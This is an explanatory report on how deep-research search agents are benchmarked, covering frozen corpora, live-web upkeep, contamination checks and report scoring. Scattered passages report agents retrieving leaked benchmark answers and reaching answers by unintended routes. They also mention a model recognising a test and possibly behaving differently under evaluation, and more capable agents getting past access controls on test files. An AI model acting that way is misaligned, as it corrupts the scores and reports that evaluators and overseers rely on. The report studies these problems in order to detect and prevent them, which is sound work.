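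Both models could answer most of the questions once they had the right pages. Qwen3-32B, an open model, was 25 points behind GPT-4.1 with the neural search, and a live test would show only this gap. With the evidence supplied, it was only 10 points behind, so most of its disadvantage was in finding the evidence. It searched less than once per question on average, compared with nearly nine times for GPT-4.1.

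A corpus of 100,000 pages is tiny compared with the web, so Chen and colleagues added nearly 10 million more documents and tested two models again. The search methods ranked in the same order, as they concluded, but the gap between the methods shrank. Qwen3-32B's advantage from neural search fell from 6.9 points to 1.7. Both models were also weak searchers, making fewer than two searches per question, so the test offers little evidence about how a strong agent would cope with the larger corpus.

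Results on BrowseComp-Plus also look much better than results on the live version of BrowseComp. The tables in Li and colleagues' paper include four systems with scores on both:

| System | BrowseComp-Plus (stored) | BrowseComp (live) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenResearcher | 54.8% | 26.3% |
| Kimi-K2 | 35.4% | 14.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 20.8% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16.4% | 8.9% |

The order is the same, but the stored scores are 1.8 to 2.5 times as high as the live ones. The stored version leaves out 436 questions because its makers couldn't assemble the evidence for them. These questions may be harder than average, which probably explains part of the difference. The smaller collection of pages should also make the evidence easier to find. With RetroSearch, however, storing the pages lowered most scores, so no general correction would turn a stored score into a live one.

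### A corpus that nobody built for the questions

Every page in BrowseComp-Plus is there because it answers a question or came up in a search related to one. A search method might do well on such a collection and fail on a larger, more varied one. *CMASS* (Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues, 2026) instead tested agents on ClimbMix, which Nvidia assembled for training language models. ClimbMix has 553 million documents, about 5,500 times as many as BrowseComp-Plus.

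The hard part was finding questions that these documents could answer. AI agents broke existing questions into separate facts and searched ClimbMix for evidence of each one. Other agents looked for alternative answers that fit, and one of the researchers reviewed the results. The final set has 423 questions from four older datasets, including only 80 of the 830 in BrowseComp-Plus. The team kept 243 of the 423 unchanged and had to edit the rest, including the answers to 23. So although the corpus was assembled independently of the questions, the questions were selected and edited to fit it.

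Even so, the results support one of the main findings from BrowseComp-Plus. The strongest model tested, GPT-6.1 Sol, missed 34 of the 423 questions when it had to search. It answered 32 of those 34 correctly when given the supporting documents. The experiment also shows that a model may know many of the answers without searching. On the 80 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 85.0% with the search tool and 52.5% without it.

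A larger or more independent corpus doesn't by itself make scores comparable. In *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the small model Qwen3.5-4B on BrowseComp-Plus with three search methods. It scored 23.6%, 41.9% and 48.1% on the same questions and pages. With their harness, GPT-OSS-120B scored 12.4 points above the best published result with the same search method. A fair comparison therefore has to fix the search tool and harness too, or at least report them.

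### Reports from a stored web

Most of these tests use short answers, but *DeepResearchGym* (Ning, Coelho and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to long reports. Its main corpus is the English part of ClueWeb22-B, about 87 million pages from a 2022 crawl of frequently visited sites. It also offers a crawl from the end of 2024 with over 180 million documents.

The search tool ranks pages by meaning and gives stable results across runs. A second tool returns the saved text of any page in the collection. Reports still cite the original web address, but the judge can check each citation against the version the agent read, so edits to the live page between the run and the grading don't change the score.

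Ning and colleagues took 1,000 questions from Bing searches that had led users to click on many pages. An LLM judge extracted the main points from the clicked pages and checked how many each report included. The team ran five systems, once with their usual commercial search and once with the stored one. The best system, GPT-Researcher, covered 60.6% of the main points with commercial search and 64.7% with stored search. OpenDeepSearch's coverage rose from 32.9% to 42.8%.

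Pages from 2022 led to better reports than current ones, probably because the answer key came from pages that people had clicked on in the same crawl. A report with newer information would get no extra credit for it, and might lose marks if it left out an older point. Ning and colleagues chose ClueWeb22 as the default for these questions because it fits them well. The result shows that the stored search works for this benchmark, but it doesn't show that old pages are better for research.

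The systems finished in nearly the same order with both kinds of search. On key points, only two systems swapped places, and they had been almost level at 33.0% and 32.9%. However, these systems were easy to rank because GPT-Researcher was far ahead and two of the five were not built for long reports. Scores on individual questions were less stable, especially for citations. An agent's citation score on a question often changed with the search engine because the agent found different pages and made different claims. Perplexity's and OpenAI's systems have no scores for the stored copy because they were run only with their own search.

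Because a stored corpus doesn't change, researchers can use it to study the effects of changing how agents get information. In *AgentWebBench*, Zhong, Shen and Xiong (2026) took 100 large websites from ClueWeb22-B and compared an agent that searched all of them through a single index with one that had to ask a separate AI agent for each site. Using separate agents generally led to worse results, though the gap was smaller for larger models. On the live web, a difference like this could have come from the sites changing between runs.

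The simplest kind of frozen corpus is a dated copy of Wikipedia. DRBench Pro uses one, and so does *CORE* (2026), which tests agents on the English edition of 1 November 2023. Its corpus has 6,083,989 articles, excluding redirects and very short pages, and its 232 questions come from BrowseComp. Another team can reconstruct such a corpus from the date and a few rules, without a special crawl. But a Wikipedia corpus is a narrow test of research, because the articles share one style and one set of editorial rules, and an agent seldom has to decide whether a source is trustworthy. Language models are also typically trained on Wikipedia, so an agent is more likely to know the answer already.

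### Evidence from training agents

Developers also use stored pages to train agents, and some of their results seem to strongly support frozen corpora. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts many tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds. One attempt can involve hundreds of searches, so training on the live web is slow and expensive.

In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues trained a small model with simulated search instead. They had an agent write questions from a collection of documents, predicted what another agent would search for when answering them, and saved the relevant web pages in advance. They did this for general web search, finance and science. Search fees were $17.52, compared with $4,548 for training on the live web, and the average wait for search results during an attempt fell from 186 seconds to 0.8.

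Chen, Faria and colleagues then tested the agents on the live web. The untrained model scored 27.5%, the one trained with live search 35.4% and the one trained in simulation 38.2%. They conclude that simulated training carried over without loss, although earlier work had found a gap. *ProMMSearchAgent* (2026) reports that an agent trained on a local copy of Wikipedia was 1.88 points less accurate than one trained with live Google search, but took less than a tenth of the time to train. *SearchGym* (2026) also reports good results on the live web for agents trained offline.

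All three scores in the DR Tulu 2 comparison come from the live web. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can learn useful search skills from stored pages, but not that a test on stored pages would have ranked the three agents in the same order.

A good training environment may need to be unrealistic. Chen, Faria and colleagues found that training with a weaker search tool made the agent more persistent and more accurate on the live web than training with a stronger one. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the simulated search was designed to leave details out of its snippets. Training with it raised the number of pages agents opened per task from 2.5 to 4.0, while training with a real search engine lowered it to 1.5, because real snippets often contained enough information. The agents trained in simulation scored higher, with an F1 of 50.3% against 45.6%. Used as a test, the same simulation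 would penalise agents for relying on snippets, even where that works well on the real web.

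## How can a benchmark on the live web stay valid?

A benchmark on the live web goes out of date unless its makers maintain it or write tasks whose correct answers won't change. Most teams do some of both. They put dates in questions, replace old questions with new ones, or mark reports against criteria that don't depend on a single answer. None of these methods controls what an agent finds when it searches, so scores from different months are still hard to compare unless someone reruns the older agents.

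### Putting a date in the question

The easiest method is to ask about a fixed date. The answer to "Which countries ban phones in schools?" may change every few months, but the answer to "Which countries had a national ban on phones in schools in force on 1 March 2026?" should stay the same.

*VistaHop* (He, Yue and colleagues, 2026) adds a date to any question whose answer might change. Each of its 600 tasks is based on a picture. In one, the agent must recognise two shipping companies from the logos on containers in a port, follow a chain of facts from each company to a city, and subtract one city's founding year from the other's. The answers are short, so a program first looks for an exact match and a language model judges the rest. The automatic verdicts agreed with human annotators' verdicts on 90.8% of a sample of 300 outputs.

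Adding a date to a question fixes its answer, but search results can still change. He and colleagues acknowledge that rankings and page availability will change and that new pages will be indexed. They argue that this adds noise and makes the search harder without invalidating the task. It could also make the search easier, for example if someone published a list of phone bans. Some dated questions do get harder with age. A ministry's website may describe only the current rule on phones, so an agent asked about March 2026 would need an old news story or an archived page.

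Adding a date to a question doesn't help much if the answer is a figure that gets revised. A government may publish its economic growth for 2025 and correct it a year later, leaving two defensible answers to the same question. Benchmark makers can avoid this by specifying which edition of the statistics they want.

### Writing new questions from recent events

As a dated question gets older, newer models become more likely to have learned the answer in training. Some teams therefore regularly replace their questions with new ones about recent events.

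Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025), in *LiveNewsBench*, automated most of this work:

1. A program takes major events from Wikipedia's archive of current events.
2. GPT-4.1 turns each event into a search query. The program collects articles from about 100 news outlets, dated from 3 days before the event to 11 days after it.
3. GPT-4.1 removes articles about other events, which leaves an average of 5.3 per event.
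4. GPT-5.1 writes a question with a short factual answer that requires more than one of the articles. Its instructions rule out answers that may change over time.
5. GPT-5.1 answers the question again from the same articles. The program keeps the question only if the two answers agree.
6. GPT-5.1 checks the question against a reworded version of the rules.

One of the researchers then read questions that had passed all these checks until 200 were approved, rejecting about 15% along the way. A reader from outside the project rejected 19% of a sample of 100 and agreed with the researcher 92% of the time. The automatic checks therefore help but miss some bad questions. GPT-5.1 both writes and checks the questions, so if it misreads an article the same way twice, the mistake will get through. Zhang and colleagues mostly report results on the 200 questions that a person approved.

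In *EvoBrowseComp*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a similar idea to write much harder questions. AI agents search the web for facts that appeared after 1 January 2026 and combine several into one question. Recent facts are too scarce to form a long chain on their own, so a question may also include older ones, but its answer must come from a recent fact. One agent checks the recent facts against other sources, because early reports are more likely to be rumours. It also discards older facts that are too well known.

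Six language models then attempt each question three times. If more than 80% of the 18 attempts give the same "wrong" answer, the team assumes the question has several valid answers and drops it. It also drops questions that all six models get right.

Dropping those easy questions makes the test harder, but it may lower the six models' scores more than others'. All six had answered those questions correctly, while a model outside the group might have missed some. Claude Opus 4.8, which was not one of the six, scored 46.2% on the English questions, while Qwen3.5-397B, which was one of them, scored 42.0%. The filter may explain part of that gap.

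The two benchmarks have very different costs and schedules:

| | LiveNewsBench | EvoBrowseComp |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | 340, including 200 that a person approved | 400 in English and 400 in Chinese |
| Planned refresh | Every three months | Every year |
| Cost of one release | About $700 | About 40,000 GPU hours |
| Result of human checks | About 15% rejected before inclusion in the approved set | 12.2% of a sample of 400 had a fault |
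| Who marks the answers | GPT-4.1 | GLM-5 |

EvoBrowseComp needs about 50 GPU hours per question. Wang and colleagues say they update it only once a year because of this computing time and the shortage of recent facts. The LiveNewsBench team can update more often, but it has committed to refreshing the human-checked questions for only two years, depending on interest.

Neither schedule controls the subject matter. A quarter full of elections may produce easier questions than a quarter full of obscure court cases. The EvoBrowseComp team plans a yearly update that removes questions most of the best models can answer without searching, then adds new ones. Neither step checks whether the answers to the remaining questions are still correct.

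### Working backwards from a known source

Java and colleagues avoid most of the work of researching correct answers for LiveDRBench by starting with each answer and writing a question for it. For one group of tasks, they took an existing dataset that lists the properties each scientific paper reported for a material, and turned each list into a question. One task gives a direct band gap of 3.37 electronvolts and an exciton binding energy of 60 millielectronvolts, among other properties, and the agent has to find the material and the paper.

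The same procedure can produce new questions from next year's papers. The other categories include identifying a flight incident from details in the official investigation and listing all the films that meet several conditions. Java and colleagues describe how to write more questions for categories that hold 59 of the 100 tasks. The rest, such as the 17 tasks that the team wrote by hand from research abstracts, would take more work to renew.

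A language model compares the agent's claims with the ground truth. An agent that names the right material but the wrong paper gets no credit, which makes it harder to score well from memory. OpenAI's agent had an F1 of 0.504 for materials and 0.735 for papers when the two were scored separately, but only 0.314 when both had to be correct.

The main weakness is that several things may fit the same description. The team checked each question for this, then read every claim from every agent it tested and added the correct ones to the ground truth. That was fair to those agents, but an agent tested a year later could find a second material that fits the description in a new paper and lose marks for it, unless someone repeats the reading by hand. Questions made by working backwards also still need dates. For example, one task calls for animated films rated at least 95% on the review site Rotten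 Tomatoes, and a film's rating can change when new reviews come in.

### Marking reports without a fixed answer

When a task calls for a long report, a benchmark's makers can't list every acceptable answer in advance. *LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025) therefore fixes the grading criteria instead of the answer. Its 100 tasks took more than 1,500 hours of human work to build, or about 15 hours each.

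The team interviewed and surveyed potential users, then hired experts to draft the kinds of questions those users wanted answered. The team showed the drafts to two deep research agents and asked what needed clarifying. The experts used the replies to make each task's audience, scope and format more explicit. Some tasks also contain a placeholder for the test date. One task is to write a report for undergraduates on the history of artistic styles "up to the present", with the test date filled in.

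GPT-5 wrote a checklist for each task, and human experts corrected it. For example, the checklist for a question about the size of the American market for enterprise AI services has nine items. One is whether the report gives the market size for both 2024 and 2025.

This kind of checklist lasts longer than an answer key because it doesn't specify the figures, but that also means a report with the wrong figures can pass. Wang and colleagues therefore check the accuracy of citations separately in DeepEval, their marking suite. The placeholder also changes the task a little every time someone runs it, so an agent tested in 2027 has to cover two more years of art than one tested in 2025.

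A marker has to go back to the web to check figures that keep changing. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) describes KNOWS, a benchmark that does this. In each of its 110 tasks, an agent researches something and presents its findings as a document, spreadsheet or set of slides. Each task has its own marking program, which combines fixed rules with language models. The programs fetch the pages the agent visited and check whether the information in the finished file could have come from them. For a spreadsheet of investments, the program compares the share prices with current market data. The programs agreed with an expert on 82% of a sample of 100 verdicts (Cohen's kappa 0.64).

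Fetching the sources again keeps the answer key up to date, but it can introduce errors. If the program checks a share price the day after the agent recorded it, a correct price may look wrong. The problem grows with the number of sources. *WANDR*, which Perplexity released in July 2026, has 500 tasks that require large collections of data with supporting evidence. Anyone who fetched all that evidence again would almost certainly find some pages changed or blocked, and would need a rule for marking them. Perplexity also sells a research agent, so it has a commercial interest in how the benchmark ranks its competitors, and results from an independent team would be more convincing.

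### Repairing and retiring tasks

Some websites will close or change, however carefully a team writes its tasks. When nobody is responsible for repairing the affected tasks, each research group makes its own repairs, as happened with WebVoyager.

Gill and colleagues try to prevent this with a published maintenance policy, modelled on that of Mind2Web 2, another live-web benchmark. They wrote most of their tasks so that the information is available on several sites and shouldn't change with time. For the exceptions, they made a list of 20 tasks and 23 web addresses that the marking depends on. They have committed to four things:

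- People will check the listed pages by hand at regular intervals. The team will test an automatic check alongside this and switch to it only once it proves consistently accurate.
- If a change to a website makes a task much easier, much harder or impossible, the team will repair the task or replace it with a similar one.
- Every change to a task or its marking program will create a new version of the benchmark, and the old versions will stay available.
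- Anyone can report a task that has stopped working.

The policy doesn't specify how often the checks will happen, so a task could be broken for months before anyone notices. Replacing tasks is also labor-intensive. Gill and colleagues estimate that each task took 9 to 18 hours of expert work, so replacing all 20 vulnerable ones would take 180 to 360 hours.

The archived versions are meant to keep old results "interpretable and reproducible". The results do seem interpretable, since a reader can look up exactly which tasks an old score covers. Whether they are reproducible is doubtful, because the archive contains the tasks and the marking programs but not the web as it was, so rerunning an old version may give a different score.

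### Comparing scores when the questions change

Suppose one agent scored 55% last month and another scores 60% this month, after the benchmark's makers replaced some of the questions. The scores alone don't show whether the second agent is better or the new questions are easier.

There are two ways to find out. The makers can rerun the old agent on the new questions, or they can keep some questions in both sets and compare the agents on those. In this invented example, each month's set has 100 questions, and 40 of them are the same:

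| | Last month's set | This month's set | Correct on the 40 shared questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A (older) | 55% | 63% on a rerun | 20 last month, 20 on the rerun |
| Agent B (newer) | – | 60% | 18 this month |

When the benchmark's makers rerun agent A on the new questions, it scores 63%, three points ahead of agent B. Comparing B's 60% with A's earlier score of 55% would have made B look five points better. A hasn't changed, so its eight-point gain may come from easier questions, helpful new web pages or luck. Running each agent several times helps to account for luck.

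If the makers can't rerun A, they can still compare its 20 correct answers from last month with B's 18, but this is weaker evidence because A and B searched the web a month apart. The two-question difference also means very little, since with only 40 questions each score has a standard error of about eight percentage points.

If the new set is easier by the same amount for every agent, the makers can subtract A's eight-point gain from B's score and estimate that B would have scored 52% last month. But the amount may differ between agents. If a third agent, C, rose from 40% to 42% when rerun, the correction based on C would be two points. The makers can rerun several old agents to check whether any single correction is reasonable. If it isn't, they should report only the new scores.

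Reruns quickly become expensive. Testing ten old agents on 100 new questions adds 1,000 runs at every refresh, or 3,000 if each agent gets three attempts at each question. Some reruns are impossible because a company has withdrawn the old model or changed the product without changing its name. Shared questions cost much less, but they stay in use for longer, so their answers have more time to leak or go out of date, and someone has to check them again before each round.

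The design of a benchmark can rule out one of these options. LiveNewsBench takes its test questions from the latest two months of news and moves older ones into its training data. Because it refreshes every three months, no two test sets will share a question, so comparing results over time requires reruns. EvoBrowseComp will keep any questions that most models can't answer from memory, so its test sets should overlap somewhat. Agents can be compared fairly on the shared questions if the answers are still correct, but these questions are not a random sample of the old set, so they can't show how much easier or harder the whole benchmark has become.

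### Running agents on the live web

Even with good questions, a live test needs a few further precautions, because the web can change between one agent's search in March and another's in June.

**Testers should run all the agents in the same short window.** A few hours is best for prices and news, while a few days may be short enough for subjects that change more slowly. Testers should also mix up the order, so that one agent doesn't do all its work on Monday and another on Friday. He et al. randomised the order of their questions, but they say only that they collected their results in 2026, so readers can't tell how far apart the runs were.

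**Evaluators should record the search as well as the answer.** For each search, He and colleagues log the provider, the query, the time, and the rank, address, title and snippet of every result. They need this record because the service that supplies their Google results doesn't disclose which version of the ranking system it uses. The log should also include the agent's settings and budget. In the EvoBrowseComp experiments, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 34.5% on the English questions with its reasoning set to "high" and 16.5% with it set to "max". At "max", it exceeded the limit of 40 tool calls on 75.5% of the questions. Without the settings and budget, someone could mistake the difference in scores for a change in the web.

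**Testers should save every page the agent reads.** They should save the version that the agent received, including any error message. This isn't always possible with commercial products. Gill and colleagues tested two, Comet and Atlas, that don't provide a full record of their actions. Testers can still save the pages cited by such products as soon as the report is finished.

**Testers should mark the work at once.** In EverydayBench, the same finished work scored lower when it was marked a month later. If testers have saved the pages, they can mark citations later without this problem, but they should still check prices and other changing facts on the day of the run.

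Testers who control the search tool can also store its results during the window and return the same list whenever two agents send the same query. Agents that word their queries differently will still see different pages.

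## How can we tell research from recall or a leaked answer?

A correct answer doesn't prove that an agent found it by research. The model may have learned the fact in training and searched only to confirm it. Its training data may have included the benchmark's questions and answers. Or the agent may have found a copy of the benchmark online during the test. NIST, the US standards agency, points out that this kind of leak can happen even when the benchmark is newer than the model.

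An agent can legitimately answer from recall, and a user who wants a settled fact may not care where it came from. But people mostly use research agents to find things the model doesn't know, and a score that depends on recall is a poor guide to how well an agent does that.

### What models can answer without searching

A closed-book control is a run of the same questions without any search tool. In *LiveBrowseComp*, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran one on several established benchmarks. They gave each model four attempts at a question and counted it as correct if any attempt was right. On BrowseComp, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 20.4% without search and MiniMax M2.5 scored 44.5%. Search added 49.4 points for DeepSeek but only 28.5 for MiniMax.

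Taking the best of four attempts makes recall look stronger than it would in ordinary use. A model with a 14% chance of being right on each attempt would score about 45%. The closed-book instructions also encouraged guessing.

Next, the team removed every page that supported an answer from the stored pages of BrowseComp-Plus, and gave the models a tool to search the irrelevant and misleading pages that remained. The average score fell from 26.1% without search to 6.2% with it. Fan and colleagues conclude that agents use search mainly to confirm their own guesses, and do badly when they find no confirmation.

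The instructions may explain part of that drop. The closed-book instructions were to give a best guess, while the search instructions were to investigate rigorously and cross-check sources. An agent that abandons an unsupported guess is arguably following the search instructions.

In the search records, more than half of the agents' queries used information that had first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a page. This isn't necessarily a fault, since a person researching an obscure question also thinks of candidates and checks them. More worryingly, the agents used supporting evidence within three rounds of retrieving it less than a third of the time.

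A closed-book control can't separate general knowledge from answers leaked in training. Claude Mythos Preview scored 24.0% on BrowseComp with no tools and no reasoning, and 86.9% with search, according to *Section 6*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for the model. The notes treat the 24.0% score as a sign of some contamination, but a model with broad knowledge might reach the same score without having seen the questions.

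Researchers have designed tests to detect whether a model was trained on benchmark questions, but further training can hide the evidence. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) examines a model trained on test questions and then with reinforcement learning. Before the reinforcement learning, one detection method ranked leaked questions above clean ones about 85% of the time. Afterward, it did so 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Several other methods were close to guessing from the start.

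### Questions that models can't have memorised

Fan and colleagues' alternative, released in May 2026, is a set of 335 questions that depend on recent and little-known facts. They built it in five steps:

1. They collected records from six databases covering news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sport and earthquakes.
2. They kept events from the previous 90 days, then removed famous ones and any whose details might still change. For films, they favoured those with few votes and no box-office takings.
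3. Annotators turned each event into a puzzle with several steps and one short answer. At least one clue had to depend on a fact from those 90 days, and the answer could not appear in the first three pages of search results for the question.
4. Reviewers checked the evidence and looked for older pages that would make the recent ones unnecessary. They also looked for other answers that fitted, using candidates from four language models.
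5. Three more people tried to solve each question. The team dropped it if any of them succeeded within 30 minutes.

One question asks for the title of a film from March 2026. Its clues include a production company named after a budgeting method from the 1970s.

Without search, every model scored below 2%. With search, all 11 did much worse than on BrowseComp. These scores are averages over four attempts, so they aren't directly comparable with the best-of-four figures above:

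| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | 35.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | 28.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% | 27.9 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 40.0% | 27.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 62.4% | 31.7% | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.4% | 38.3% | 23.1 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 60.6% | 30.5% | 30.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 |
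| GLM 5.0 | 59.0% | 28.5% | 30.5 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | 13.8 |

Fan and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.74 between the two benchmarks, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and a Chinese counterpart. They conclude that rankings on older benchmarks no longer reliably predict performance. But much of the change in rankings comes from DeepSeek v3.2, which rose from last place to sixth. Without that model, the correlation calculated from the table's scores is about 0.92.

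### Were the new questions simply harder?

To find out, the team had a separate group of people try both sets using web search. They had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, in similar amounts of time.

This is good evidence that the puzzles are about equally hard for people, but they may not be for agents. Recent, obscure facts probably appear on few pages, and all the agents used the same search service. If that service was slow to index new pages, or a site blocked automated readers, an agent could fail where a person with a browser would succeed.

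If the loss of recall caused the fall in scores, models that recalled more should have fallen further. MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions from memory and Kimi-K2.5 answered 19.7%, yet their scores fell by almost the same amount (32.4 and 30.1 points). A closed-book score can miss some of the benefit of memory, since a half-remembered name may guide a search without being enough to answer the question. Even so, something besides recall seems to have contributed to the fall.

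A cleaner experiment would have the same annotators write questions about equally obscure events from, say, 2020. If agents did just as badly on those, recency would not be the problem. If they did better, a closed-book run would help show whether memory or better-indexed pages explained the difference.

The near-zero closed-book scores won't last either, because newer models will be trained on text about events in 2026 and the questions are public on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models.

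### Meeting the answer during the test

In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, an early study by the company Scale AI, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) traced leaks to Hugging Face. They ran three of Perplexity's search agents on three public benchmarks and searched the logs for Hugging Face addresses containing the benchmark's name. Such addresses appeared for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions. The rate was about 1% for SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and 2% to 4% for GPQA, a graduate-level science test.

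When the researchers blocked Hugging Face and reran the affected questions, accuracy on them fell by about 15%. Even if that means 15 percentage points, the drop would lower the total score on Humanity's Last Exam by only about half a point.

They also limited the search to pages from before each benchmark's release. Scores fell on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA, which could mean that copies on other sites had been helping. But the date limit also removed legitimate new pages, such as research papers, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from leaks.

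Answers to older exam questions are more likely to have leaked. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports a web search for 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. For 13.8% of them, the search snippets contained both a large part of the question and the correct answer.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, checked the text that an agent retrieved as well as the addresses. They ran the open agent Tongyi DeepResearch on six sets of medical questions. It retrieved both the question and its answer for 24% of the questions in MedMCQA, which come from Indian medical entrance exams, but for only about 1% in the newer MedXpertQA. When this happened on MedQA, a set based on US licensing exams, the share of correct provisional answers jumped from 8% to 90% in one step. (The researchers counted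 a missing answer as wrong.)

The paper's estimate that leaks can raise a score by up to 4% is less convincing. It seems to come from 149 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, on which the agent scored 24.8% overall and 20.8% when no suspicious web address came up. But the questions with no suspicious address may have been harder. The detector found an explicit answer for only 3 of the 149 questions, which could add at most about 2 points to the overall score.

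An agent can also find many leaked answers and gain little from them. For 60 of 100 MedQA questions, Google's agent visited pages that contained both the question and its answer. But it scored 97% without search, so the leaks could not raise its score much, and it scored 99% with search.

Sometimes it isn't clear what counts as a leak. Wang and colleagues also tested an agent from Valyu, which appears to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed. Its leakage rate was zero on MedQA but 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles. A good researcher would look for the original study, but once an agent finds it, the question no longer tests medical reasoning.

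### What Anthropic corrected on BrowseComp

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes two corrections to its BrowseComp scores. An improved check flagged three more answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. Anthropic marked them wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

In a version where several agents worked together, the check flagged 11 problems. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, eight of the answers were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered the score by 0.87 points instead of 0.24.

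Anthropic has also reported that the model recognised the benchmark as a test, so agents may behave differently under evaluation than they do with users.

Corrections of a quarter of a percentage point matter mainly when two systems are nearly tied. In June 2026, for example, R&D World (2026) listed Claude Opus 4.8 at 84.3% on BrowseComp and GPT-5.5 at 84.4%.

### Which remedies work?

Blocking web addresses works for copies that testers know about. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic applied a blocklist to both the search tool and the page reader. Another model then reviewed every transcript for leaks the blocklist had missed, and people checked the cases it flagged. On a frozen corpus, testers can also exclude specific sources from the results, as FutureSearch does in Deep Research Bench.

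Restricting access to the original files is less effective. Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA were behind access controls on Hugging Face, but other users had uploaded open copies. Some users had removed the canary string, a marker that helps developers exclude a benchmark from training data. Encryption should keep the original file's text out of search results, but it doesn't help once someone posts a readable copy. Han and colleagues also warn that more capable agents may get past simple access controls or encryption.

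Keeping test questions private avoids putting copies on the public web, but it also prevents outsiders from checking them for mistakes. Testers still have to send the questions to the agents, whose searches may pass through several companies' systems. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents* describes how agents' searches can also leave traces on the web that later agents find. Private questions are therefore safest when testers also control the search tool.

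### When the model's memory is out of date

Relying on memory can also make an agent wrong. When asked for a five-day itinerary in Normandy, Gemini 3.1 Pro included the Bayeux Tapestry Museum, which is closed until October 2027. It found the closure when asked directly about the museum. The benchmark *BLINDTOCHANGE* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, October 2026) measures how often agents miss such changes when the request doesn't mention them.

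They used Wikidata, a public database, to find 2,078 deaths and 751 departures from office between February and June 2026. Language models then wrote two kinds of question about these events. A direct question asks, for example, whether the computer scientist Tony Hoare is alive. An indirect one asks for veteran British computer scientists who could write a new foreword for a book. An agent fails the indirect question if it recommends Hoare, who died in March.

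An agent might leave someone out by chance, without learning of the change. To limit this, the researchers kept an indirect question only if the model recommended the person in all three of its trial answers without search. They then tested each model on up to 200 questions of each kind. These are the results with the companies' own search tools and a high reasoning setting:

| Model | Deaths: asked directly | Deaths: not mentioned | Departures: asked directly | Departures: not mentioned |
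|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 92.0% | 98.5% | 93.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 87.5% | 99.5% | 85.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 100% | 72.5% | 99.0% | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.5% | 69.0% | 96.0% | 85.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 98.5% | 64.5% | 91.0% | 74.5% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 86.0% | 34.5% | 89.6% | 72.2% |

The models failed mostly because they didn't check. Phukan and colleagues found this by recording every search in a shared harness. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and reasoning setting, at least 75% of the failures on questions about deaths involved no search that could have revealed the death. Claude Opus 4.7 ran no search at all on 23% of these questions at the high reasoning setting. When it searched at least twice, it got 78% right.

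More reasoning usually helped because it made the models search more. In the shared harness, GPT-5.4's score on the indirect questions about deaths rose from 35.5% with low reasoning to 94.5% with high reasoning. Phukan and colleagues suggest telling agents to verify the facts they rely on, but they didn't test this. Models in the shared harness already had instructions to search before answering potentially time-sensitive questions, so a general reminder may not be enough.

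These figures don't show how often everyday answers are out of date, because the researchers chose questions where the model's memory would mislead it. The questions are also recommendation requests, not long research tasks. But the same fault could affect a report on school phone bans if the agent assumed that a minister or policy it remembered was still in place.

### A procedure for checking a score

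Three checks help show where an agent's correct answers came from:

1. Run a closed-book control with the same model, the same number of attempts and the same instructions about guessing. Then look at the search results for the questions it missed. Suppose an agent gets 70 of 100 questions right with search and 30 without, and 28 questions are right both times. With search, it answered 42 of the 70 questions it had missed from memory, or 60%. To compare several agents, use the questions that none of them answered from memory.
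2. Find the pages that contain the benchmark's questions or answers, block them, and rerun the affected questions several times. Leave ordinary evidence pages available. Rerun some unaffected questions too, to see how much the scores vary by chance.
3. Inspect the search records to see where each answer first appeared. If it was in the model's reasoning before any page supported it, the search probably only confirmed a guess. If it was on a copy of the benchmark, the answer leaked. A language model can do the first pass, but people should check its work. Wang and colleagues' detector found 83% of the leaks that people had identified in one set of questions.

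With some commercial products, outsiders can inspect only the cited pages. None of the three checks would catch an agent that relies on outdated memory. To test for this, testers can add pairs of questions about recent changes, one that mentions the change and one that doesn't.

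## How is the content of an open-ended report scored?

Most benchmarks score the content of a long report either by comparing it with another report on the same question or by checking it against a list of criteria. A comparison can give credit for good material that nobody expected, but the score depends on the other report. A list shows what a report contains and lacks, but covers only what its writers thought of.

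*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of rubric, from broad to narrow: holistic rubrics give one overall mark, analytic rubrics mark several qualities separately, and atomic rubrics consist of yes-or-no checks. Most recent benchmarks for research reports use atomic rubrics.

### Comparison with a reference report

RACE, the method Du and colleagues developed for DeepResearch Bench, uses both a reference report and a list of criteria. An LLM judge does most of the work:

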